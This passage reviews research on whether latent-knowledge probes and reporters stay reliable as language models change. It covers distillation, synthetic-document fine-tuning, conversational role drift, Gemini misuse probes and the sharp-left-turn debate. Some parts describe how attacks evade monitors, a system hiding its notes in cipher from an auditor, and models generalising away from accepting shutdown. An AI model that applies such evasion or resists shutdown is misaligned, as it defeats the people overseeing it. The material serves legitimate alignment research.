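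Developers could also check each update without labels by asking Rₖ, reading Mₖ, and Rₖ₊₁, reading Mₖ₊₁, the same questions. Since the two predictors are nearly the same, most answers should agree, and each disagreement means either that the predictor changed its belief or that the update went wrong. This could reveal a simulator that replaced the translator in the object mode. It couldn't help with facts that only the signal mode represents, because Mₖ had no belief about them. ARC saw a similar limit in a proposal to train several reporters and favor those that agree, since that proposal can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators.

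The size of each update is also informative. If most updates take 1,500 bits, one that takes 10,000 stands out. A faithful addition of 12,000 bits would stand out too, so developers can use a large update only as a sign of where to look. Once the first simulator is in place, a 500-bit update that extends it to another mode would not stand out.

A more ambitious check would test whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for the normal reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes that reason as the camera picking up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage looks the same for a different reason. A detector that could distinguish the two reasons could flag the first forecasts that depend on a new mode, even if nobody had thought to stage such a case. It might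 also flag many harmless forecasts that the predictor had begun to calculate in a new way. According to ARC's 2026 account, the idea is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Developers who detect a failure can't repair it just by going back to the saved copies and repeating the update, because the simulator for the signal mode will still take 2,000 fewer bits than the translator, and the penalty will select it again. They would need labeled cases that only a translator for that mode gets right. Otherwise, they would have to stop the predictor from developing the mode and lose whatever capability it brings.

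## How probes and trained reporters fare when the model changes

The experiments on real networks are much simpler than ARC's induction over training steps. Researchers fit a probe on one version of a model and use it on another version, or in a setting that changes the model's activations. Some keep the probe frozen, some fit a new one, and a few do both. Many probes detect something other than truth, such as whether a request is harmful, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's beliefs.

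### Truth directions in larger models

Marks and Tegmark found truth directions in Llama-2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. In each model, they fitted a direction on one set of statements and tested it on another. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of the directions' success the wording of the statements could explain. Garg trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same statements, without using a language model, and called their accuracy the floor. If a probe does no better than the floor, its score is no evidence that the model represents truth.

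The table gives accuracies, with 0.5 for guessing:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | "Smaller than" comparisons | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
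| Affirmative city statements | Negated city statements | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first two rows are good evidence for a truth direction. Probes trained on number comparisons judged Spanish translations almost perfectly, even though the wording of a number comparison doesn't help with judging a translation. A high score on the number comparisons themselves would have been much weaker evidence, because wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 there.

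In the third row the cues reverse. A classifier may learn that "larger than" statements tend to be true when they begin with a big number, but every such cue is wrong for "smaller than" statements. The 13B probe made nearly the same mistake, while the 70B probe did about as well as guessing. In the last row the larger model did worse, and its probe was wrong more often than right. Increasing model size helped a lot in one test, hurt in another and made little difference in the other two.

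Marks and Tegmark used labeled statements to fit a new direction in each model. The Llama-2-13B probe can't be applied to Llama-2-70B, because the smaller model's activation vectors have 5,120 numbers and the larger model's have 8,192. Their 70B probe is therefore an updated reporter, and the test measures whether it works on a new subject within the same model. Even a clear improvement with model size would not show that a probe keeps working when the model changes.

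A developer who replaced the 13B model with the 70B model and refitted the probe on affirmative city statements would have had a worse reporter for negated statements.

### Distillation and instruction tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took frozen probes from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them to two further-trained versions of each. One is a chat model, which the developer trained to follow instructions. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

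The probes detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained them on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and always tested them on types of prompt that they had not seen. The table compares the frozen probe with a new one fitted on the successor. All figures are AUROCs:

| Base model | Probe on base model | Distilled: frozen probe | Distilled: new probe | Chat: frozen probe | Chat: new probe |
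|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probes lost at most 0.011. They often gained a little because harmful and harmless requests were slightly easier to tell apart in the successor models. Fitting a new probe always helped, but only by 0.006 to 0.033.

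The models had nevertheless changed inside. Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and found that distillation had rotated it by 30 to 35 degrees and chat training by 17 to 34 degrees. If the two groups of prompts formed equal round clouds and rotation were the only change, a frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them after a rotation of θ. For the distilled models this predicts 82 to 86 per cent. The frozen probes kept 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their scores. The angle did not predict which probes would do well, so measuring it can't replace testing the probes directly.

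AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A developer who wants to block requests must also choose a cutoff, and the cutoff transferred less well to the distilled models. Tsatsos applied the probes to 1,319 benign prompts that sound dangerous, taken from another collection. With the same cutoff, the same probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of these prompts as harmful on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. If a truth probe changed in the same way, it could call many more false statements true while its AUROC stayed the same.

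The probes also respond partly to a prompt's wording. A classifier that used only the text scored 0.728 on the first set of prompts, well below the probes, but on the second set it scored 0.640, only slightly below the weakest probe's 0.669. A probe that responds to alarming language has a good chance of still working after the model changes, much as a human simulator would, because the prompt's language stays the same.

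Tsatsos had also planned to look at models trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces the successful ones. But the available examples had barely changed from the base model. The cosine similarity between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998 for each prompt, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. A frozen probe would almost certainly work on such models, but that is little evidence about whether it would work on models that reinforcement learning had changed more.

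Other tools also tend to keep working after fine-tuning, with exceptions. Tsatsos describes *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (2024), in which Kissane and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into a dictionary of features. When they replaced the activations of the Mistral-7B chat model with a reconstruction from the base model's dictionary, the chat model kept 98.85 per cent of its performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01 per cent for a dictionary made for the chat model. But the same method worked poorly on Gemma v1 2B. Tsatsos also cites *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic detected models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The directions their probes used worked across models with different hidden goals only if the models came from the same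 base.

### Fine-tuning on false documents

Truth probes did worse in an experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers invent facts, generate many documents written as if those facts were true, and train a model on the documents as if they were ordinary text. In the main experiment, the documents describe an imaginary AI company and the odd habits of its language model, with the aim of making the trained model adopt those habits.

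Nutter and colleagues compared two ways of training a habit into Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. In one, they trained the finished chat model directly. In the other, which they call grafting, they trained the base model and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. For each method and model, they made four versions, each with a different habit.

Before any of this training, they fitted truth probes on the unmodified chat models. The probes learned from 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. When Nutter and colleagues left out one of these four subjects and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama. They then froze the probes and applied them to the changed models:

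| Frozen probe's result | Unmodified | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: true vs false statements (AUROC) | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Qwen: real vs fictional things (AUROC) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Qwen: gap between real and made-up things (points) | 30.0 | 18.6 | 9.7 |
| Llama: true vs false statements (AUROC) | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Llama: real vs fictional things (AUROC) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
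| Llama: gap between real and made-up things (points) | 28.6 | 20.7 | 11.1 |

The probe estimates the probability that a name refers to something real. The last row for each model is the average probability for real things, such as penicillin, minus the average for names the researchers made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. In Llama this gap shrank by more than half while the AUROC barely changed. The probe still ranked the names in nearly the same order, but its probabilities were closer together, so a fixed cutoff would have become less useful.

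The probe may not have been at fault, because the training had changed the models' statements about what was real. Nutter and colleagues also measured how the models completed sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is". After direct training, Qwen's average probability of "real" for made-up names rose from about 6 to 60 per cent, while its average for real things stayed at about 91 per cent. By contrast, the frozen probe's average for made-up names rose only from 45 to 50 per cent, and its average for real things fell from 76 to 60 per cent.

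The model may have learned to output claims that unfamiliar things exist while still representing those claims as doubtful, in which case the probe was more faithful than the output. Alternatively, the model's truth direction may have moved away from the probe's, which would make all of the readings less distinct. The fall on ordinary true and false statements suggests that this shift caused at least some of the change, because documents about an imaginary AI company should not affect how a model represents facts about cities or Spanish words. Fitting a new probe on each changed model, with ordinary facts as labels, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the new probe restored the gap between real and made-up things, the model's truth direction had moved away from the old probe's.

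How the researchers trained the models also mattered. In one variant, they put a tag in front of every training document, which lets a model connect the strange content with the tag. With the tag, the frozen probe's AUROC on true and false statements in directly trained Qwen was 0.970, almost the same as in the unmodified model. The tag also made the model show the intended habits less.

None of these models became more capable. Direct training lowered Qwen's average on capability tests from 80.7 to 75.1 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that a modest amount of training can disturb a truth probe without a jump in capability. It doesn't show whether training that teaches a model facts about the world would disturb the probe in the same way.

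Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable, because the model's activations can shift across a frozen probe's decision boundary while the behavior the probe was meant to detect continues. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines this problem.

### Probes carried through pretraining

A language model gains much of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and applied them to later ones. The probes predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, so developers can follow its progress without making it write out thousands of answers. The questions cover general knowledge, mathematics,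 reasoning and programming.

Linear probes did badly even when the checkpoint stayed the same, with an average AUROC of 0.58. Liu and colleagues therefore built two larger reporters. The first, a submodel probe, is a small transformer that takes in the activations from every layer. The second, a LoRA probe, makes its prediction by running the model itself with small learned changes to its weights.

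| Reporter and model | On the checkpoint it learned from | Frozen, on the final checkpoint | Later reporter, on the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel probe, OLMo3-7B | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| LoRA probe, OLMo3-7B | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| Submodel probe, Apertus-8B | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |

The frozen reporters come from step 200,000 of OLMo's training and step 400,000 of Apertus's. The later reporters for OLMo come from step 1,400,000, and the one for Apertus from the final checkpoint. The submodel probe continued to work well over a long stretch of training, although a later version was always better. The LoRA probe lost most of its advantage over guessing. Liu and colleagues explain that its adjustments fit the weights it was trained with, and those weights keep changing.

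They conclude that the link between activations and success is an "invariant property" of the model's architecture. The results don't support a claim this strong. As a model improves, questions that were easy for it mostly stay easier than the rest. A reporter that only estimated question difficulty would therefore keep a good AUROC from one checkpoint to the next, even if it captured nothing about how the model had changed.

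Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the submodel probe does rely heavily on difficulty. They damaged an OLMo checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's average success rate fell from 50 to 29 per cent, but the probe's predicted rate fell only from 52 to 46 per cent. The AUROC on the damaged model was still about 0.76, so the probe kept ranking the questions well but missed most of the drop in success rate. This would be a serious failure for a latent-knowledge reporter, because a developer wants to know the model's current beliefs.

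### Drift within one conversation

A model's activations can change meaning without any training. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave it yes-or-no questions, each followed by each possible answer in turn, and fitted a probe to separate the factual answers from the false ones.

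After Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few deliberately wrong answers, their first probe scored false answers to basic science questions as more factual than true ones. The probe had apparently learned which answer the context called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore fitted new probes on examples both with and without the opposite-day instructions, and always labeled the answers by whether they were actually true.

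They then replayed whole conversations to the model and measured the new probes' readings along the way with a margin:

margin = Σ [score(question, true answer) − score(question, false answer)]

The sum runs over all the questions in a set. The margin is positive if the probe mostly scores the true answers higher, and negative if it mostly scores the false ones higher. In one conversation, a user talks to a language model about its consciousness. In another, the model begins to teach the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

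The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in much the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy had fallen only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts, but from 78 per cent to zero on questions about chakras. A developer who checked the probe halfway through with general science questions would have found nothing wrong.

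Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. If it had really come to believe in chakras, the probe's reading would have been correct. They replayed an argument in which two copies of a language model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious, and the probe's readings switched with the speaker. A belief is unlikely to reverse at every change of speaker, so the probe was probably tracking what the current speaker would claim. Science-fiction stories changed the readings much less, even one about a language model that becomes conscious, presumably because the model could treat them as fiction.

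The label-free search method of Burns and colleagues did no better. It usually scored below chance on questions about the subject of a long conversation, and it sometimes failed on general questions too.

The effect was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion version, and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. This evidence comes from only one family of models and a few conversations, but it gives a reason to doubt that a reporter validated on a small model will be as steady on a larger one. Refitting the probe after a capability jump wouldn't solve the problem if developers used only short prompts. They would need examples from long conversations, labeled by what the model believes rather than by the role it is playing, and these are hard to get.

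### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model was the same in training and testing, but the prompts were different. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and short conversations, while the tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly computer code, with a harmful request somewhere inside.

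The table gives the percentage of attacks that each method missed, along with false alarms on long harmless prompts:

| Method | Short attacks | Long attacks | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
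| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 0.7 |

Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get a model to ignore its safety training. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight.

The linear probe misses nearly every long attack because it averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 5, and the 900,000 tokens of code around it each score −1. The average is almost −1, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless, even though it scores the harmful tokens correctly. The sliding-window probe averages 10 tokens at a time and reports the highest average, which in this example is 5.

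This design change cut the share of long attacks missed from 88 to 3 per cent, without any long training examples. Training on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues got the best balance of cost and accuracy by letting a probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent of the total, to a language model. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

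Some shifts remained difficult. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as parts of a story, the sliding-window probe missed 42 per cent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same prompts, missed 21 per cent. The probe also missed about a quarter of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such attacks.

A capability jump could cause similar problems even if every old activation kept its meaning. People give more capable models longer documents and harder tasks, so a frozen probe will face inputs unlike those in its tests. For cyberattacks, the researchers knew which requests were harmful, so they could predict the shift, build test cases, compare designs and keep the one that worked. Developers of a latent-knowledge reporter could do the same only for prompts about familiar facts.

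### Cases that the experiments leave out

The researchers knew the right answers in all of these experiments, so the results don't show what happens to a reporter on questions beyond human ability. The experiments also leave out some cases that researchers could test now.

One untested case is knowledge that a model acquires after the probe is fitted. Tsatsos's distilled models may have learned a great deal, but the probes detected a distinction that the base models already made. Nutter and colleagues came closer to testing this with their truth probes, because the models had learned new claims, but those claims were false and the models became less capable. Nobody in these experiments fitted a truth probe to a model that could not solve a class of problems, trained the model until it could, and then checked the old probe on those problems.

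A second open question is whether a probe that still works after the model changes is a direct translator or a human simulator. Researchers could start with the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, in which probes fitted on easy questions transferred fairly well to hard ones. They could fit a probe on such a model, make the model much more capable while keeping its planted errors, and test whether the frozen probe still reports the truth on problems the original model could not solve. They could run the same test on a probe refitted after the change, using only problems the original model could solve.

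The experiments also don't test ARC's proposal to update a reporter at every step. When researchers fitted a new probe, they started from scratch with fresh labels and didn't penalize it for differing from the old one. Comparing the two methods over the same training run would show whether small updates preserve anything that refitting loses. The comparison would be most informative if the model developed a second mode of prediction during the run, because ARC expects the updates to fail there. Researchers would first need a network in which they could recognize both modes.

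## The argument that reporters generalize worse than capabilities

In all of these experiments, the models changed because researchers trained them or gave them new prompts. In July 2022, Soares argued that a real capability jump would change a model in ways that a reporter couldn't follow. He was assessing whether each of the field's main research plans would still work after a sharp left turn.

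Soares wrote his objection to reporters as a dialogue with "imaginary Ryan", named after the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real people's plans. Imaginary Ryan wants to train a reporter alongside a model as it becomes generally capable, so that developers learn as soon as the model starts to consider deceiving them. Another system would then use the reporter's answers to bring out the bad behavior during training, where gradient descent could remove it. The plan depends on gradient descent being able to decode any intelligence it can create.

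Soares's reply has three premises:

1. The model may gain much of its ability outside gradient descent.
2. Its concepts may then change so quickly that the reporter can no longer read them.
3. A reporter that does keep up must be highly capable itself, so developers have to secure its honesty too.

Developers would therefore end up with either a reporter that can't read the model or one that they have no good reason to trust.

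Soares compares the reporter to brain imaging. He imagines scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The animals have a hunger instinct but no concept of inclusive genetic fitness (success at passing on genes, including through relatives). The scientists plan to correct the animals' motives once the animals are clever enough to understand the concept. They also decode the visual cortex, and their tools keep working up through the primates. Then one species suddenly invents an internal language and many abstract concepts, and the tools are of little use for reading its thoughts about topology.

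The old readings could stay correct in this story. A tool that decodes what a monkey sees might still decode what a mathematician sees, but it can't read the thoughts that now matter most. Similarly, a reporter could still answer questions about the diamond if the predictor kept representing diamonds in the old way, but it would fail on anything the predictor represented only in its new concepts.

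### Gains made outside gradient descent

Steven Byrnes argues in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that people are the best evidence that a mind can gain abilities without changing its basic design. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Similarly, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new data.

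Christiano accepted that models might also improve in this way. He described four ways it could happen and explained why none seemed decisive.

A model might search internally, for example by generating hypotheses and keeping those that fit the data. Christiano thinks aligning such a search is much like aligning gradient descent. It is harder because developers can't adjust the inner search directly, so training has to teach the model to align it. This can work only if training rewards an aligned search and an aligned search is nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He sees no reason in principle why either condition would be impossible to meet.

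Patterns of thought might also compete inside a model, and those that are good at gaining influence could come to dominate even if the model never predicted they would work well, much as a catchy idea can spread among people without helping them. Christiano considered this potentially trickier because the model has less control over the process. The model might have to run a deliberate search more powerful than this accidental one, which he thought would be tough but not obviously impossible.

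The other two sources are a model that reasons about how to think better and a model that deploys new algorithms with their own alignment risks. In both cases, Christiano mainly hopes that a model that is aligned so far will try to stay aligned. Similarly, if people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that increased it. The model might still fail, just as people who want to flourish might build an AI with different goals. But it would also be working on the problem, and Christiano would treat it as he treats future generations of people, who will face similar problems.

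These replies mostly concern the model's goals and are less reassuring about reporters. Developers want a reporter partly because they don't know whether the model is aligned. If they rely on the model's good intentions to keep the reporter accurate, the reporter is no longer an independent check.

Another participant in the discussion described how a language model with frozen weights could write down hypotheses, test them, record the results, and use its notes to design better prompts for itself. The whole system could become much more capable without any gradient steps, and outpace an auditing model whose weights were also frozen. The language model might even write its notes in a cipher.

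Suppose the SmartVault ran on such a system. Over several months it experiments with the camera and records that a pattern of voltages, which it names "type 7", lets the diamond leave the room without changing the footage. Later it picks a type 7 plan because such plans have a high rating in its notes. If it also works out what will happen to the diamond, a reporter may still find the answer in its activations. Writing the notes in cipher wouldn't prevent this, because the model has to decipher them to use them. But the model may read only the rating, in which case its activations don't contain the fact that the diamond will be gone, even though the notes do. The developers could let the reporter read the notes as well, but it would have to interpret terms that the system invented after the reporter's training ended.

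There is therefore good evidence that the first premise could hold. Lampinen and colleagues' work also shows that a probe's readings can reverse within a conversation while the weights stay fixed, although the model in that case was playing a role and had not become more capable. It is much less certain how much of a future model's ability will come from sources other than training.

### Concepts that change too quickly

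ARC plans to keep the reporter up to date at every step of gradient descent, so Christiano saw nothing new in the claim that the model's concepts might become unreadable. If gradient descent changes the concepts, the claim amounts to "you might not be able to solve ELK". If something else changes them, the claim repeats the point about capability gains outside training.

The speed of the change still matters for the induction. Suppose developers update the reporter after every gradient step, but the model works by itself for a month between two steps. A single update then has to cover a month of new concepts. With the invented figures used earlier, seven new layers of abstraction in that month would be enough for the penalty to select a human simulator. The developers could also update the reporter during the month, but they would have to notice that the concepts were changing and find labeled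 cases involving the new ones.

Christiano asked for an example of a computation on which the reporter would fail. He wanted to discuss what the model is computing and why its conclusions stay accurate in unfamiliar situations, and then ask whether the reporter's answers would too. ARC does this for several abilities that could extend far beyond training, such as using a robust causal model of the world or making longer chains of valid deductions.

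Suppose the predictor was trained on problems that take up to four steps of deduction, and now proves in 40 steps that a plan will lose the diamond. Its conclusion is reliable because every step is valid. A reporter that reads the conclusion will be just as reliable, provided that the predictor stores it in the same form as before. A reporter that learned to redo the reasoning itself may manage four steps but fail at 40. The longer proof is therefore a reason to expect failure from reporters that redo the reasoning, but not from reporters in general.

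Soares could reply that the dangerous computations are the ones people can't describe. Christiano anticipated this objection. Researchers can take a fact about how to reason that people discovered only through experience, and ask whether their method would have worked if nobody had discovered it. They can also imagine a model that relies on a fact about physics or mathematics that no human knows. Most of ARC's approaches, such as penalizing computation time, don't depend on whether people can explain why the model's reasoning works, so he saw no reason to expect them to fail where human understanding ends.

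If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the second premise is much weaker, because the concepts people care about should survive the jump. Soares praised this research for attacking the real problem, since it aims to identify a model's concepts in a way that survives changes in its ontology. But he expected the hypothesis to be wrong in the way that matters. Even with stable concepts, Wentworth wanted a guarantee that no important or dangerous reasoning bypasses the structures that interpretability tools read. The type 7 plan shows the need for this guarantee, because the system might keep its old variable for the diamond but choose plans without using it.

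Experiments give the second premise little support so far. The frozen probes in Tsatsos's models kept working even though distillation rotated the direction by 30 degrees or more. But those models had not gone through anything like the change Soares describes, so their results don't refute him. The claim that a model's concepts will change faster than a reporter can follow remains a conjecture.

### A reporter that keeps up

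Soares thinks reading the new model would mean decoding an alien and probably messy mind. This might take so much capability that the first systems able to do it would already have gone through a sharp left turn. The developers would then be trying to keep a highly capable system truthful, which is the problem they hoped the reporter would solve.

Christiano replied that the reporter in ARC's setup is an output head that shares the predictor's computation, not a separate AI that has to interpret that computation. If the predictor has already computed where the diamond is, the head needs only a rule for looking up the answer, and the lookup takes very little intelligence even if computing the answer took a great deal.

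The two men are therefore imagining different reporters, and who is closer to right depends on how hard translation is. ARC's own counterexamples make it hard to assume that translation will always be easy, since they depend on translators that grow larger than a model of human reasoning. But a reporter can be large without being dangerous, just as a dictionary can have ten million entries and no goals. A reporter would look more like the one Soares fears if it had to plan or search to translate, for example by trying out many hypotheses about what an unfamiliar state of the predictor means. Neither side has shown how much planning or search a real reporter would need.

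Soares also argues that truth is a harder target than a physical object. A diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, whereas the truthfulness of an answer depends partly on what the listeners believe, which translations of an unfamiliar concept would mislead them, and what a speaker can honestly leave out. This complicates questions like the one about miasma. It matters less for the cases ARC cares about most, in which a thief has plainly taken the diamond and the reporter says it is still in the room.

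Even if Christiano is right about what a reporter is, developers still have to make sure it answers accurately. Even a human simulator that has no goals and is much less capable than the predictor will give the wrong answer about a flawless fake. The conclusion that a reporter may be untrustworthy after a jump could therefore be true even if the third premise is false.

### Whether the objection has to be concrete

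Christiano thought Soares was relying on an intuition that had not yet been tested much against experiments or formal reasoning. Wentworth objected that making a problem concrete may be the hardest part of solving it. If so, researchers who work only on the failures they can already describe will make very slow progress, or none, on the rest. He compared waiting for a precise statement of the problem to claiming that nobody has any idea whether an updated COVID vaccine works until a large clinical trial finishes. He also worried that this approach would produce plans that ignore unknown dangers.

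Christiano answered that "concrete" doesn't have to mean "formal". He wanted examples of the difficulty and an account of how it makes particular plans fail. He agreed that researchers should look for a deeper pattern once they have enough examples, but he didn't think the sharp left turn came from such a pattern. Existing plans already fail for simpler reasons, and he knew of none that overcame those and failed only because of a sharp left turn.

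Christiano illustrated this with a cryptography example, in which an engineer notices that attackers can secretly intercept messages between two people and starts work on a better way to distribute encryption keys. A skeptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that the engineer should worry about unknown attacks. Christiano thinks the engineer is right to fix the attack she can describe, and that people who are good at security spend most of their time on specific risks. Wentworth called this a good reply and basically accepted it. In an exchange with another commenter, Wentworth argued that researchers can notice that several plans fail in similar ways before they can state exactly why, and can then test whether the pattern is real by trying to formalize it.

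ARC's method has shown more about how a reporter could fail than Soares's argument has. The human simulator and the second mode of prediction both came from specific stories, and researchers can design tests for both. But researchers using this method can find only the failures they can imagine. Christiano finds no decisive problem in his examples, which is modest evidence about systems that nobody has built.

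Other researchers mostly disagreed with Soares about how likely his scenario is. Richard Ngo, another of the people whose views Soares had imagined, gave Soares's position a probability of perhaps 20 per cent. Rohin Shah thought a sharp left turn was unlikely, and agreed that his own plans therefore did little to address one.

### What corrects a false translation

The objection to reporters is an instance of a broader claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. According to Soares, many tasks teach a model the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as many piles of apples obey the same laws of arithmetic. He argues that once a system is capable enough, it is drawn toward these general abilities. But the same abilities can serve almost any goal, and he knows of no similar force that pulls a system toward the goals its developers intended.

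Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, explained the difference in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which Byrnes quotes. When a model has a false belief, reality "hits back" because the model's predictions fail. Nothing similar happens when a model's goal matches its training only in the cases tested.

As an example, Soares describes developers training a system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and also to let people shut it down. He expects only the training against self-deception to survive a sharp left turn, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, while being shut down would get in the way of almost any goal.

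A reporter's honesty doesn't fit neatly into either category. Suppose a thief covers the lens with a flawless photograph. If the predictor overlooks the photograph and assigns a probability of only 1 per cent to the footage the camera records, its loss is −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. Training on enough such cases will push it to represent the photograph. Suppose the reporter then reads the predictor correctly and answers, with a probability of 99 per cent, that the diamond is gone. If viewers have labeled the diamond "safe", the reporter's loss is also about 6.6 bits, even though its answer is correct. If nobody has labeled the case, the reporter has no loss whatever it answers.

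Training corrects the predictor directly against the footage, but it corrects the reporter only through people's judgments. The reporter's translation resembles values in this respect, and the broader claim gives a good reason to worry about reporters.

But unlike a goal, a translation can be right or wrong in a way that later evidence may settle. Yudkowsky argued that many different goals can each be consistent, even for a mind that reflects on them, but a clear question has only one faithful answer when the predictor has a definite belief about it. Suppose the owner opens the vault at the end of every month and corrects any labels found to be wrong. A reporter that simulated what viewers conclude from the footage would now do badly. A reporter that predicted what the owner would conclude after opening the vault would still score perfectly, even though it would be wrong whenever a thief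 left a convincing replica. Better inspections reduce the number of cases in which a human simulator can go wrong, but only as far as the inspections can be trusted.

Unlike a goal, a direct translator also becomes more accurate whenever the predictor's beliefs do, as long as the predictor keeps its variable for the diamond. If the predictor learns to recognize a new kind of tampering, the translator can report the theft without learning anything about tampering. Its accuracy would therefore generalize about as far as the predictor's. The claim that reporters generalize worse than capabilities is much stronger for human simulators, which gain nothing from the predictor's new knowledge, and for translators that rely on concepts the predictor now represents differently.

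### What human evolution shows

Soares's main analogy for the broader claim is human evolution. Natural selection favored genetic fitness, but people didn't start pursuing fitness for its own sake once they could understand it. They invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. They became able to build rockets and reach the Moon, while the behavior that selection had favored became less closely tied to fitness.

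In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes that this tells us anything about AI. He argues that the human jump came from reducing an unusual waste of learning. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies, but human culture let people pass some of it on. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution adjusts the genes only once. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of that learning, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

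AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, and usually give the next model much more, so they don't leave a comparable resource unused. Pope argues that to repeat what happened to humans, they would have to build a learner inside the training process without giving it any human objectives, devote billions of times more optimization to it than to the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He thinks no sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities.

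He also rejects the comparison between people's motives and a model that misbehaves once it leaves training. Each person learns from birth in the world they live in, so an ancient human and a modern one are more like two separate training runs than like one mind that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then put in the modern world.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replied that fully explaining one development in human history wouldn't justify ignoring evolution altogether. Ignoring it on those grounds would also mean giving up most analogies, since two cases rarely share the same mechanism. This is a fair criticism of Pope's strongest wording. But the human case is weaker evidence that AI will jump in the same way if AI training lacks the mechanism that made the human jump so fast.

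Pope's criticism applies less to the brain-imaging story because the story doesn't depend on what people want. It assumes only that a mind can develop concepts that existing tools can't read, and culture did give people many new concepts with little change to their brains. But nobody was scanning those brains, so the story illustrates how a reporter could fail but isn't evidence that one would.

Pope also expects alignment methods to keep working through jumps in capability. He lists eight methods, including the label-free search of Burns and colleagues, and 11 recent advances, such as better scaling laws and ways to store numbers using less memory during training. He doesn't expect any of the 88 pairings of a method with an advance to cause catastrophic interference.

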